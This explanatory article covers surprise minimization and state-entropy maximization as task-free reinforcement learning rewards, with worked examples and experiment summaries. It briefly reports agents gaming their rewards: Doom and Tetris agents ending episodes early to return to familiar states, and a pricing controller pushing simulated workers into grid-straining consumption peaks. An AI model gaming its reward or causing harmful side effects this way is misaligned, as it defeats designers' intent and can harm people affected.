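# Surprise Minimization and State-Entropy Maximization as Drives Toward Control

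## What does it mean for an agent to seek or avoid surprise?

Surprise minimization and state-entropy maximization are two ways of training an agent without setting it a task. Both come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. A surprise minimizer earns reward for reaching situations that its experience has made familiar, while an entropy maximizer earns reward for spreading its time over as many different situations as it can. Researchers have proposed each as a general-purpose drive that might produce useful behaviour in many environments before anyone has chosen the agent's task.

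In theory, minimizing surprise and maximizing state entropy are the same objective with opposite signs. The versions researchers have built are less opposed, and both groups use the word "control" for what their agents acquire.

### Agents, states and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard picture, in which an agent interacts with an environment in a series of steps. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of every piece on a board or of every object in a house. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, and training adjusts that rule.

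An agent has full observation if it can observe the whole state, as in chess, and partial observation if it can observe only part of it. A household robot's camera shows the room the robot is in but not the room next door, so the robot has to maintain a belief, meaning a probability distribution, about what it can't currently see. The simplest definitions of both drives assume full observation.

A designer usually supplies the reward, such as points in a game. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own experience, without being given a task. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*. They define an extrinsic reward as one that depends only on the state and the action, while an intrinsic reward also depends on the agent's policy. Both drives are intrinsic by this definition too,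 because what counts as familiar depends on how the agent has been behaving.

Most intrinsic rewards encourage an agent to seek something new. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compares 24 of them in a single training framework and sorts them into three families. The curiosity family rewards prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress, the entropy family rewards visits to rarely sampled states, and the competency family rewards producing outcomes that an observer could reliably tell apart. None of the three rewards familiarity as such, which suggests how unusual surprise minimization is.

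### Surprise, entropy and time spent

In this literature, an agent's surprise at finding itself in a state s is −log p(s), where p(s) is the probability a model gave to s beforehand. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits, so an event of probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, an event of probability 1/8 carries 3, and a certain event carries none. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) derives this formula from three main conditions: surprise should depend only on an event's probability, a certain event should have none, and the surprises of two independent events should add up. Together with some technical conditions, these leave −log p as the only candidate.

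Entropy is average surprise. For a distribution p over states,

H(p) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where the sum runs over all the states. As *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, the probability inside a surprise is subjective, and average surprise equals entropy only when the observer's probabilities match the process that generates the events.

Applying this to behaviour requires a distribution that describes what the agent does. This is usually the state visitation distribution d(s), the share of time that a policy spends in each state. For a run of T steps, *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the probability that the agent is in s at each step, averaged over the steps.

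Suppose an agent lives in a house with eight rooms, and its state is the room it is in. If it spends equal time in each room, d(s) = 1/8 for every room. Each room then has a surprise of 3 bits, so the average is also 3 bits, the most that eight rooms allow. An agent that stays in one room has d(s) = 1 there and an entropy of 0. An agent that spends half its time in the kitchen and divides the rest evenly among the other seven rooms has an entropy of about 2.4 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives the effective number of rooms, a little over five.

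The agent has to estimate its own visitation distribution, and while the estimate is poor, its surprise differs from its visitation entropy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses a simple predictor in one of its examples, which adds one to each outcome's count and converts the totals to probabilities. If the agent that never leaves the kitchen uses this predictor, the kitchen has probability 1/8 on the first step, which gives a surprise of 3 bits. After eight steps the probability is 9/16 and the surprise is 0.83 bits; after 56 steps the surprise is 0.17 bits. The agent's visitation entropy is 0 throughout. Its surprise falls because the error in its model shrinks, and this is the sense in which a place becomes familiar.

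A state can be predictable without being familiar. If an agent patrols the eight rooms in a fixed circle, its visitation entropy is the full 3 bits, even though the current room determines the next. A model that records only the share of time spent in each room assigns 3 bits of surprise to each step, while a model of the transitions between rooms assigns none. Keller and colleagues distinguish entropy rewards from curiosity because an entropy reward encourages broad coverage even where the agent can already predict what will happen. In their basic form, both drives use the first kind of model, which ignores the order of events.

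### The two objectives

Side by side, with d standing for the visitation distribution that a policy produces, the objectives are:

- entropy maximizer: choose the policy that maximizes H(d);
- surprise minimizer: choose the policy that minimizes H(d).

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) states the first. It argues that an agent without a reward can still find out what is possible in its environment, and that a policy that covers the states as evenly as it can is a natural way to do so. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) adds that the agent gathers data that will be useful for whatever task comes later. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) proposes that occupying as many future paths of actions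 and states as possible is the goal of behaviour itself, and that food and other rewards are means of keeping those paths open. The quantity it uses is the entropy of paths, which is related to H(d) but not the same.

The argument for minimizing surprise starts from living things. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), who introduced SMiRL, the best-known surprise-minimizing algorithm, observe that organisms maintain an orderly niche against forces that would break it down. People, for example, build cities supplied with water, food and electricity, which reduce their exposure to heat, cold and storms. The idea descends from the free energy principle, a neuroscience theory that organisms act to keep their surprise low. The argument is strongest in what Berseth and colleagues call an unstable environment, where varied events happen even if the agent does nothing purposeful. In a quiet house,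 an agent can minimize surprise by simply staying in the kitchen. Critics often raise this objection, which is known as the dark-room problem.

Each objective gives the agent a reward at every step. An entropy maximizer receives −log p(s) for arriving in state s, where p is its current estimate of its own visitation distribution, and a surprise minimizer receives log p(s). *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) trains agents on both objectives, using the same estimate and changing only the sign. Both rewards change during training because they depend on which states the agent visits, which depends on the policy, which the rewards in turn change. Adamczyk and colleagues describe this circular dependency as a main reason why maximizing entropy takes so much computation.

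Seeking and avoiding surprise differ in two ways besides the sign of the objective. First, Berseth and colleagues show that an agent's average surprise under its model is never below the true entropy, so lowering average surprise lowers an upper bound on entropy. Raising it only raises that bound; entropy may have risen too, or the agent may have found states that its model describes badly. Second, the agent reaches the maximum entropy over the house's eight rooms, 3 bits, only by spending equal time in each, but it can reach the minimum, 0 bits, by staying in any one of them. Maximizing entropy therefore determines how the agent should divide its time, whereas under minimization the room it ends up in depends on the environment, the starting point and the early course of training.

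### Surprising compared with what?

Reinforcement learning usually proceeds in episodes, runs that begin from a starting state and end with a reset. How surprising a state is depends on whether the agent compares it with the current episode or with all its experience since training began. Methods that seek surprise and methods that avoid it have usually differed in this comparison. Berseth and colleagues note that novelty-seeking methods measure surprise against all prior experience, while their own agent minimizes it within each episode. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, describe the model behind that agent's reward as "episode-local".

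One agent can fully satisfy both drives if surprise is measured within each episode and entropy over the agent's lifetime. For example, an agent could pick one of the eight rooms at random at the start of each episode, go straight there and stay. Ignoring the few steps of walking, its visitation entropy within any episode is 0 bits, the minimum possible. Over many episodes it spends an eighth of its time in each room, so the entropy is 3 bits, the maximum for eight rooms.

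Standard definitions of the maximizing objective do not exclude this agent. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) lists three common versions of the visitation distribution: the long-run distribution, a discounted one in which later steps count for less, and the plain average over a finite number of steps. All three use the probability of being in a state at a given time, which already averages over possible runs. Viteri and colleagues constructed a three-state environment in which this loophole is harmful. One action at the start would reveal an unknown fact about how the environment works, but every policy that maximizes the discounted visitation entropy instead goes to a random state that reveals nothing, and stays there.

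*Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (2023) closes the loophole by measuring the entropy of each run before averaging. An agent that picks a room and stays there then scores 0, and a good explorer has to cover the whole house in every run. So measuring novelty over a lifetime and surprise within an episode is a convention, and some entropy-maximizing methods don't follow it. Hugessen and colleagues reverse the sign of the minimizer's reward and keep its within-episode model, which makes the two drives opposites.

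An agent can also use both time spans at once. *Never Give Up*, one of the 24 rewards that Keller and colleagues compared, multiplies novelty within the episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime. It gave the best results in their image-based tasks that require combining simpler skills. This is evidence only about novelty seeking, but it suggests that the time span affects what an agent learns, and that a fair test of the two drives should use the same span for both.

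### Both drives as control

If a cat wanders evenly through the eight rooms and its position counts as part of the state, an agent that sits in the kitchen no longer scores 0 bits, because the cat contributes 3. To lower the entropy, the agent has to shut the cat in one room. The cat is a disturbance, a source of change that the agent did not cause, and shutting it in is control in the everyday sense. Rhinehart and colleagues, who use the example of an agent fencing in a goat, equate gaining control over an environment with making its future states more predictable. The result depends on what counts as the state. If the agent sees only its own room and treats what it sees as the whole state, it can lower the entropy just by closing the kitchen door, because the cat's movements outside no longer count.

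Hansen, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Entropic Desired Dynamics for Intrinsic Control*, say informally that an agent has mastery of its environment when it has maximized the effective number of states it can reliably reach. By that standard, an agent that can get to any of the eight rooms whenever it chooses has far more mastery than one that has only managed to stay in the kitchen.

The literature doesn't agree on whether control means seeking surprise or avoiding it. Moreno-Bote and colleagues associate control with avoiding surprise, contrasting theories that promote controllability and homeostasis with theories that foster diversity and curiosity. Hugessen and colleagues associate it with both. They compare an agent's visitation entropy with that of an agent acting at random, and treat a large departure in either direction as a sign of control. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained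 entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) finds that empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions can give an observer about what follows, combines controllability and variety. He also notes an apparent conflict between wanting varied observations and wanting unsurprising ones.

Visitation entropy alone is not enough to determine whether an agent has control. An agent locked in a bare cell has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that moves at random through a house with open doors can have 3 bits, but neither controls anything. Judging control also requires knowing what produced the entropy and whether the agent could have changed it.

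## How does an agent learn to minimize surprise?

SMiRL, the algorithm that Berseth and colleagues introduced, has two parts that learn on different timescales. A density model estimates how probable each state is from what has happened so far in the current episode, and starts over in each new episode. A policy learns to maximize the reward that the density model produces, and keeps what it has learned from one episode to the next.

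Each step of an episode goes as follows:

1. The policy chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state s.
2. The agent looks up p(s), the probability that the density model gave to s before s occurred, and receives the reward r = log p(s).
3. The agent adds s to its record of the episode and refits the density model to the whole record.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then uses these steps to increase the probability of actions that led to a higher total reward. Hugessen and colleagues, for example, used DQN, which trains a neural network to estimate the total future reward of each action.

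The agent has to compute its reward before it refits the model. Suppose the agent in the house with eight rooms uses the simple predictor that adds one to every count, and has spent eight steps in the kitchen. The bedroom then has probability 1/16, so moving there produces 4 bits of surprise. If the agent refitted first, the bedroom would have probability 2/17 and the surprise would be only 3.1 bits, because the model would already have counted the state it was meant to predict.

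The reward at each step is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive. An agent that could end an episode early would avoid further negative rewards by doing so, which is why the method needs episodes of a fixed length.

Later variants fit the density model to different sets of observations. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020) uses recent observations, while *Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization* (2020) uses a batch that can span several episodes. Such a batch penalizes an agent that picks a random room at the start of each episode and stays there, because the batch contains many rooms and none of them is very familiar.

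### Why the reward limits entropy

Let d be the true distribution of states and p the model's distribution. For any state, −log p(s) = −log d(s) + log[d(s)/p(s)]. Averaging over d gives

average surprise = H(d) + D, where D = Σ d(s) log₂[d(s)/p(s)].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise per step, in bits, from having the wrong model. It can't be negative. Since log₂ x is never more than (x − 1)/ln 2, −D is at most Σ[p(s) − d(s)]/ln 2, which is 0 because both distributions add up to 1. D is 0 only if p(s) = d(s) for every state. For the agent that spends half its time in the kitchen, H(d) is 2.4 bits. A model that gives each room a probability of 1/8 produces an average surprise of 3 bits, so D is 0.6 bits.

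Berseth and colleagues add up this inequality over an episode of T steps. In the form that Hugessen and colleagues restate, it is

H(s₁) + … + H(s_T) ≤ the expected value of −log p₀(s₁) − … − log p_{T−1}(s_T),

where p_{t−1} is the model after t − 1 states. The right-hand side is the expected total reward with its sign reversed, so a policy that earns more reward lowers a ceiling on entropy.

This argument works for a model fixed before the run begins. SMiRL's model learns from the run itself, so whether the inequality holds depends on which entropy H(s_t) denotes. Suppose it is the uncertainty about step t across many episodes. For the agent that picks a random room and stays there, that is 3 bits at every step, or 300 bits over 100 steps. Its total surprise under the add-one predictor is only about 35 bits, so the inequality fails. For an agent that always starts in the kitchen and patrols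 in a fixed circle, the position at any given step is certain, so the left-hand side is 0, but the total surprise is about 314 bits.

An inequality does hold for each run separately. Let d now be the share of time that one run spends in each state. No distribution fixed in advance can give that run a total surprise below T × H(d). The add-one predictor gives a run the average of the probabilities that all possible fixed distributions would give it. This average can't exceed the highest of those probabilities, so the predictor's total surprise is also at least T × H(d). For the agent that stays in one room, the total surprise is 35 bits and the bound is 0. For the patrol, they are 314 and 300 bits. In this sense the reward does limit visitation entropy, but only within an episode.

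The bound is tight under two conditions. First, the episode must be long enough that the extra surprise from learning the distribution is small when averaged over its steps. For the agent that stays put, this extra surprise averages 0.35 bits a step over 100 steps and 0.06 over 1,000. Second, the density model must be able to represent the true distribution, which the models in use often can't do.

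### What the density model leaves out

A table of counts works for eight rooms but not for a screen of pixels, because almost every image is new. Researchers therefore use models that describe each part of the observation separately.

The simplest model treats the observation as a list of independent on/off (Bernoulli) variables. Hugessen and colleagues use it for games on a grid. Each variable records whether a certain type of object occupies a certain cell, and its estimated probability is the share of steps so far in which it did. The first time a type of object entered a cell, the estimated probability would be 0 and the surprise infinite, so a working version has to keep the estimates away from 0 and 1.

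If eight on/off variables record which room the agent is in, a model that treats them as independent doesn't capture the fact that exactly one of them is on. For an agent that divides its time evenly among the rooms, average surprise under this model settles at 4.35 bits instead of 3, however much experience the agent gets. Treating variables as independent can also remove the agent's incentive to coordinate them. Two lamps that always switch on and off together, each lit half the time, have a joint entropy of 1 bit, but their average surprise under the independent model is 2 bits. It would also be 2 bits if the lamps switched separately, so the agent gains nothing by synchronizing them.

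For observations with continuous values, the usual choice is an independent Gaussian, or bell curve, for each variable. *Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization* writes the reward, up to a constant, as

r = −Σ [log σᵢ + (sᵢ − μᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²)],

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of variable i. The second term penalizes distance from the mean, while the first rewards a narrow spread, which means that things have so far stayed much the same. For continuous variables p is a density and can exceed 1, so surprise can be negative and has no lower limit as σᵢ approaches 0.

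A bell curve has a single peak. If a room's temperature has alternated between 10 and 30 degrees, the fitted mean is 20, and the agent would earn its highest reward at a temperature that has never occurred.

For images, Berseth and colleagues also fit Gaussians to learned features. They use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it from them. Distances between these numbers can reflect what an image contains better than distances between pixels. But details lost in compression don't affect the reward. For example, if the compressed version of a scene leaves out a small cat, the agent's reward doesn't depend on where the cat goes.

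### What the policy has to observe

The penalty for being in the kitchen falls as the room becomes familiar, so to a policy that observes only the current room, the same situation seems to be penalized differently at different times. Such a policy also lacks the information it needs to act well, because whether an agent in the hall should turn towards the kitchen or the bedroom depends on which of them it has made familiar.

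*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) illustrates the problem with a task whose reward differs between odd and even steps. The best policy alternates, but an agent can't learn to do so if it can't tell odd steps from even ones. Adding the missing information to the state solves the problem.

SMiRL therefore gives the policy an augmented state (s, θ, t), which consists of the ordinary state, the density model's parameters θ and the time step t. Including the parameters makes the reward a fixed function of what the policy observes. The time step is needed because it determines how far the next observation will move the parameters. If the agent has spent half its time in the kitchen after two steps, one more step there raises the share to 67%. After 200 steps, it raises the share to 50.2%. Once the next state is known,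 the augmented state contains everything needed to compute the next parameters, which restores the conditions that standard learning algorithms assume. The policy can also use the time step to judge how much of the episode remains, and so whether there is still time to benefit from an action that lowers reward at first.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested this remedy in a maze with the opposite reward, −log p(s). Agents that also received the model's mean and standard deviation covered more of the maze than agents that received only the reward. In tests with a related reward based on visit counts, the remedy helped even policies with memory, which could in principle have learned to keep their own counts. The researchers also gave trained agents false counts that showed every location except one as already visited. The agents headed for that location, so they were evidently using the counts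 to find what was new. A surprise minimizer needs the same information to return to familiar states.

Furutanpey and Dustdar instead freeze everything that defines their reward for a fixed window of training, update it, and freeze it again. The policy then needs no extra inputs, and the standard guarantee that value estimates converge applies within each window. However, the reward responds to new experience only when a window ends.

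### The price of a shelter

An agent that minimizes surprise sometimes has to accept more surprise now to have less later. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that faces changing weather and can build a house. The same example appears in Robohub's *emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*.

Suppose that each step outside produces 3 bits of surprise, that building takes two steps at 6 bits each, and that each step inside produces 0.2 bits. Building produces 12 bits, against 6 for waiting outside for two steps, so the agent starts 6 bits behind. Each step inside then produces 2.8 bits less than a step outside. After two steps inside, the agent is still 0.4 bits behind, but after the third it is ahead, with a total of 12.6 bits against 15 for an agent that stayed outside. Over 20 steps, the totals are 15.6 and 60 bits.

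An agent that considered only the next step's reward would never build. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. With these numbers and an endless episode, building is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.72. Hugessen and colleagues used 0.99, well above that threshold.

A model that learns as it goes can't produce these fixed surprise values. If the weather takes eight equally likely forms, a surprise of 3 bits means that each has probability 1/8, and these probabilities already sum to 1. A surprise of 0.2 bits means that being inside has probability 0.87. Together the probabilities would exceed 1, so the two values can only come from different moments in the model's history.

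Suppose the add-one predictor has 11 possible states: eight kinds of weather, two stages of building and one indoor state. At the start of an episode, each has probability 1/11, which gives 3.5 bits of surprise. An agent that builds at once experiences 3.5 and 3.6 bits of surprise in the two stages, 3.7 on its first step inside and 2.8 on its second. Waiting outside gives about 3.5 bits a step early on, so by the second step inside, building has produced less total surprise. The predictor learns slowly, though, and the surprise of a step inside doesn't fall to 0.2 bits until the 81st.

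Now suppose that the agent has first spent 80 steps outside and met each kind of weather ten times. The weather now produces only about 3 bits of surprise per step, but everything else has become more surprising. Each stage of building produces 6.5 bits, as does the first step inside. The agent would need about 39 steps indoors to make up for the extra surprise of building and entering the house. If the episode lasts 100 steps, only 20 remain, so the agent would experience less total surprise by staying outside.

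When the density model is learned, the surprise a change adds depends on how long the agent has lived without it. Over many episodes, the policy can learn that building the house early reduces total surprise, but at the start of each episode the house is as surprising under the density model as the storm.

### Predicting the next state instead

SMiRL's density model ignores the order of events. Under the add-one predictor, an agent that patrols the eight rooms in a fixed order accumulates the same total surprise as one that makes the same visits in random order.

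*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) minimizes the entropy rate, which depends on the order in which an agent visits states. The entropy rate is the entropy of the agent's path divided by the path's length, in the limit of a very long path. If the next state depends only on the current state and the action, this equals the average uncertainty about the next state once the current one is known. The fixed patrol has a visitation entropy of 3 bits and an entropy rate of 0, so an agent minimizing its entropy rate can continue the patrol indefinitely, though it would have to give it up to minimize visitation entropy.

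The reverse conflict can't occur. Knowing the current state never increases average uncertainty about the next, so the entropy rate is at most the visitation entropy. An agent that stays in the kitchen scores 0 on both. Minimizing the entropy rate is thus the more permissive objective, and it gives an idle agent no reason to start moving. Jarne Ornia and colleagues combine it with an ordinary task reward R, and a weight k sets how much reward the agent will give up for predictability. In one version of their method, the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ is

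R + k log P(s′ | s, a),

where P is a learned model of how the environment responds. The second term has the same form as SMiRL's log p(s), but the probability now depends on where the agent was and what it did.

This reward omits one source of unpredictability, the agent's own randomness. An agent that tosses a coin at each door is hard to predict, but once it has chosen, the outcome may be certain. The full entropy rate includes the coin toss. Jarne Ornia and colleagues leave it out because it depends on the policy, whereas standard theory requires a reward that depends only on states and actions. For eight rooms in a ring, where every move succeeds, the quantities in bits are:

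| Behaviour | Visitation entropy | Entropy rate | Entropy rate without the agent's own randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patrols in a fixed circle | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin at each step to go left or right | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The main theoretical result of Jarne Ornia and colleagues is that if a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state, minimizes the reduced rate, it also minimizes the true entropy rate. They prove that such a policy always exists. Leaving out the agent's randomness can only lower the measured rate, and a deterministic policy has no randomness to leave out, so its true rate equals its reduced rate. That rate is no higher than any other policy's reduced rate, and therefore no higher than any other policy's true rate. The guarantee does not extend to random policies, as the coin tosser shows, and the reduced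 rate can't be used in the same way to maximize the entropy rate. In their simulations, agents trained with the reduced rate gave up a little reward to switch off moving obstacles.

An agent can also learn to make its actions predictable without having to make its surroundings predictable. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) minimizes the entropy of the action sequence given the state sequence. It adds α log q(a) to the task reward, where α is a weight and q(a) is the probability that a learned model assigns to the current action, given the previous action and the states before and after the current one. The model's average surprise is an upper bound on the entropy, for the same reason as in SMiRL. Simulated robots trained this way walked with more regular, repetitive gaits. A robot could earn the full bonus even in a chaotic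 environment if its own responses followed a pattern.

The choice of objective also determines which disturbances an agent has reason to remove. If a cat wanders through the house at random, shutting it in one room lowers both the visitation entropy and the entropy rate. If the cat makes the same round every day and the agent can observe where it is, the entropy rate is already 0, so an agent minimizing entropy rate has no reason to shut it in. A visitation-entropy minimizer would still gain by doing so, because even a predictable cat keeps changing the state.

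## What have surprise minimizers done in experiments?

Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL in video games and on simulated robots, choosing unstable environments where blocks fall, enemies shoot or the ground moves. In the main tests, the agent received no points or other task reward. The researchers compared SMiRL with two novelty-seeking methods. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) rewards an agent for outcomes that its own model predicts badly, and Random Network Distillation (RND) rewards it for observations unlike those it met earlier in training. They also trained an "oracle" agent on the true task reward.

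### Tetris and Doom

The Tetris board had four columns and ten rows, and the pieces had three squares instead of the usual four. SMiRL's density model used one on/off variable for each of the 40 cells, and the agent does best when few of them change. New pieces keep arriving, so the board can't stay full, but the agent can keep it nearly empty by completing rows, which then disappear. As Berseth explains in the AIhub article *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, the model comes to expect blocks only in the bottom row as an episode goes on, so blocks any higher become surprising.

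After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and no longer died, matching an oracle that lost a point for every death. Berseth and colleagues averaged this result over six training runs that differed only in their random numbers. They suggest that the surprise reward may even train agents better than the oracle's penalty, because the agent receives the reward at every step but the penalty only when it dies. Agents trained with ICM and RND built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse as training continued.

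In the shooting game Doom, the researchers used two maps on which enemies throw fireballs, and measured how much damage the agent took. The surprise minimizer learned to dodge on both maps, again over six seeds. A fireball hitting the agent produces an unusual screen, so the agent had a reason to avoid it even without a reward for staying healthy. The novelty seekers again did worse the longer they trained.

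Both games needed a change of rules before this worked. In Doom, the agents had learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because a new one returned them to a familiar opening scene. The researchers therefore switched on "god mode", which makes the player invulnerable. In Tetris, an agent could lose quickly by piling pieces into a single tower, so they added "soft resets", which clear the board after a loss but let the episode and the density model's record continue. The agents learned to avoid harm once they could no longer end the episode by dying, so the games don't show that minimizing surprise makes an agent preserve itself.

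Berseth and colleagues also ran SMiRL on several Atari games, mainly to compare entropies. They expected it to do poorly on most of them because little happens until the player acts. In Assault, the agent hid at the left of the screen but was good at shooting ships. In Carnival, it reduced the number of moving objects, which is a simple case of an agent removing disturbances.

### Keeping a simulated body upright

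The robot experiments used a simulated humanoid that moves in two dimensions. Its observations are the angles of its joints and the speeds of its body parts. A falling body passes quickly through unusual poses, which makes a fall surprising. Berseth and colleagues put the humanoid in three precarious places:

- On the cliff, it starts near the edge in a random pose, moving towards the drop at 1 metre per second. SMiRL learned to brace against the ground and steady itself at the edge.
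- On the treadmill, a small platform carries it backwards at 1 metre per second. SMiRL learned to jump forward, which kept it on the platform for longer.
- On the pedestal, random forces push it and boxes fly at it. SMiRL learned to stay on top reliably.

Over 12 seeds, SMiRL reduced the share of episodes with a fall on the cliff, the treadmill and the pedestal. The novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill, falling in many different ways. Measuring surprise on learned features instead of raw observations sped up learning on the cliff, the treadmill and one of the Doom maps.

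In the main humanoid runs, a fall could end the episode early. With continuous observations the surprise reward can be positive, so an agent that falls may lose reward it would have collected later. Part of the improvement could therefore come from ending episodes after a fall and not from avoiding surprise. When Berseth and colleagues repeated the experiment with fixed-length episodes, SMiRL still reduced falls on the cliff and the pedestal, but learning became difficult on the treadmill, so the treadmill result is the weakest of the three.

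On the treadmill, SMiRL alone also didn't explore enough to find a good walking gait. To discover one, an agent has to try many unfamiliar movements, and SMiRL's reward discourages each of them. When the researchers added ICM's novelty reward, the humanoid walked better and stayed on longer. The same kind of reward didn't improve results further on the cliff or the pedestal, where SMiRL had already found strong policies.

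### A safe room and a drawing of a house

HauntedHouse is a small maze in which enemies chase the agent. A room on the far right is safe because the enemies can't enter it, but the doors on the way change position in every episode, and the agent sees only part of the maze at a time. Looking for the doors exposes the agent to new surroundings, so it experiences more surprise at first on its way to the safe room.

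SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the safe room. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting locations the agent had rarely been to, the agent learned to search for the doors. Its surprise was higher early in the episode and much lower once it was in the safe room.

HauntedHouse is the surprise-minimization experiment that most resembles sheltering. The agent goes through a worse period at the start to reach calm afterwards, as in the example of the robot that builds a house against the weather. That example is only a cartoon in the SMiRL paper, and Berseth and colleagues did not run an experiment in which an agent built a house. In HauntedHouse the shelter already exists, and the agent needed a second reward to find it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a surprise minimizer will prefer a shelter it has discovered, but gives little reason to expect that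 it would discover or invent one unaided.

### Adding surprise to a task reward

Surprise minimization can also supplement an ordinary reward. The agent then maximizes

r = r_task + α log p(s),

where α sets how much familiarity counts. Berseth and colleagues chose α so that the two terms had a similar size. In Tetris and on the easier Doom map, the supplement made learning faster, while novelty bonuses generally made performance much worse. On the harder Doom map and in a task where the humanoid learns to walk, the gains were larger: the agents learned substantially faster and died or fell less often, over 12 seeds. Raising the difficulty of the Doom maps widened SMiRL's lead. In the walking task, the researchers sped up learning further by filling the density model in advance with eight recorded walks.

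In these tasks, failure produces unusual observations, so the added reward and the task reward favor the same behavior. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) describes a different kind of test. In its simulation, a controller sets the hourly electricity prices that office workers face each day, and the workers move their consumption to cheaper hours. The controller's task is to lower the building's energy bill. The added reward is higher when an hour's consumption is more familiar, so the controller also gains when one day resembles the next.

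The best weight was about 0.12. With it, the controller settled on its final policy after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 without the supplement, and earned the same task reward in the end. A weight of 0.01 made no clear difference. At 0.25 and above, the controller ended up with worse prices than it found without the supplement, perhaps because it had explored too little. The best weight depends on the units of the two rewards, so 0.12 can't be carried over to another problem. The speed-up is also uncertain, since the plots show variation between steps but not between repeated training runs.

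As an unwelcome side effect, the controller got the simulated workers to use large amounts of power just before the expensive hours, consistently from day to day. This lowered the bill, but if many buildings did the same, the peaks would strain the grid. Arnold and colleagues attribute this behavior to a cost missing from their simulation, not to the surprise reward. The controller had thus learned to make people's habits more regular, though only simulated people's.

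A more recent test was less successful. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared mice with learning agents in an arena of 331 cells, where a robot "predator" chases the animal and punishes it with puffs of air. The agents faced a simulated copy. The agents earned a point for reaching the goal and lost one when the predator caught them. In about 28% of runs, the mice waited near the entrance before setting off. The standard agent, which plans ahead with a learned model of the arena, never did.

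Han and colleagues penalized surprise to teach the agent to wait, but it did not learn to wait and its routes hardly changed. They attribute the failure to the penalty treating all changes alike, so that it also discourages a move from danger to safety. They then penalized situations in which the agent's value estimates differed widely between actions, and gave captures much more weight in training. This agent waited in about 32% of runs.

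That explanation is plausible, but the test isn't clean. Han and colleagues used the error in predicting the next state instead of SMiRL's density model, so their agent had no reason to prefer places where it had spent time. Their printed formulas also add surprise to the reward, although their text describes a penalty. If the code followed the formulas, the agent was seeking surprise, and the result doesn't show what happens when an agent avoids it.

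### Swarms that make themselves predictable

*Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (Kaiser and Hamann, 2024) used artificial evolution to produce controllers for a simulated swarm of 100 agents, which appears to be the largest number tried so far. Each agent has two neural networks, an actor that chooses movements and a predictor that forecasts the next sensor readings. A pair's score is the average accuracy of its forecasts, with a maximum of 1. Pairs with high scores are more likely to survive and produce mutated copies, so an actor spreads if its movements lead to readings that its predictor gets right. As in entropy-rate minimization, the score rewards predictable readings, whether or not they are familiar.

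The agents moved on a square grid whose edges wrap around. Each could turn or move forward one cell, and sense whether 14 nearby cells were occupied. Kaiser and Hamann varied the side of the grid from 11 to 30 cells and ran evolution 50 times at each size. The median score of the best pairs was between 0.71 and 0.93, depending on the size. The swarms formed clusters on crowded grids, and formed lines and pairs or spread out on less crowded ones. Agents stayed in place by turning on the spot or by facing an occupied cell, which blocked their way. Nothing in this world changes except the agents, so the swarm became predictable when they all stayed in place.

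To see how much of this order came from selection, Kaiser and Hamann generated controllers at random. Unselected controllers scored lower than evolved ones at every grid size, and on all but the most crowded grid a smaller share of the swarm fitted into its main pattern. They also picked the best predictor out of 5,000 random pairs, 50 times per grid size. The mix of patterns from these controllers differed significantly from the evolved mix at only two of the 20 sizes. So selecting for predictability largely determines which patterns appear, and evolution makes them more complete, mainly on the larger grids.

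Novelty search, which favours controllers that behave differently from earlier ones, found more kinds of pattern across all 250,000 controllers it produced, but typically fewer agents took part in them. Kaiser and Hamann acknowledge that novelty search would provide the better collection if someone picked out the best example of each pattern afterwards.

They also damaged a finished pattern of lines. Removing 12 of the 100 agents cut the share of agents in lines from 82% to 69%, and 500 steps later it was back to 80%. When they instead moved 12 agents to random places, the share fell to 48% on average and then recovered to 84%. The agents did not evolve further during either recovery, so the behaviour that had formed the pattern was enough to repair it.

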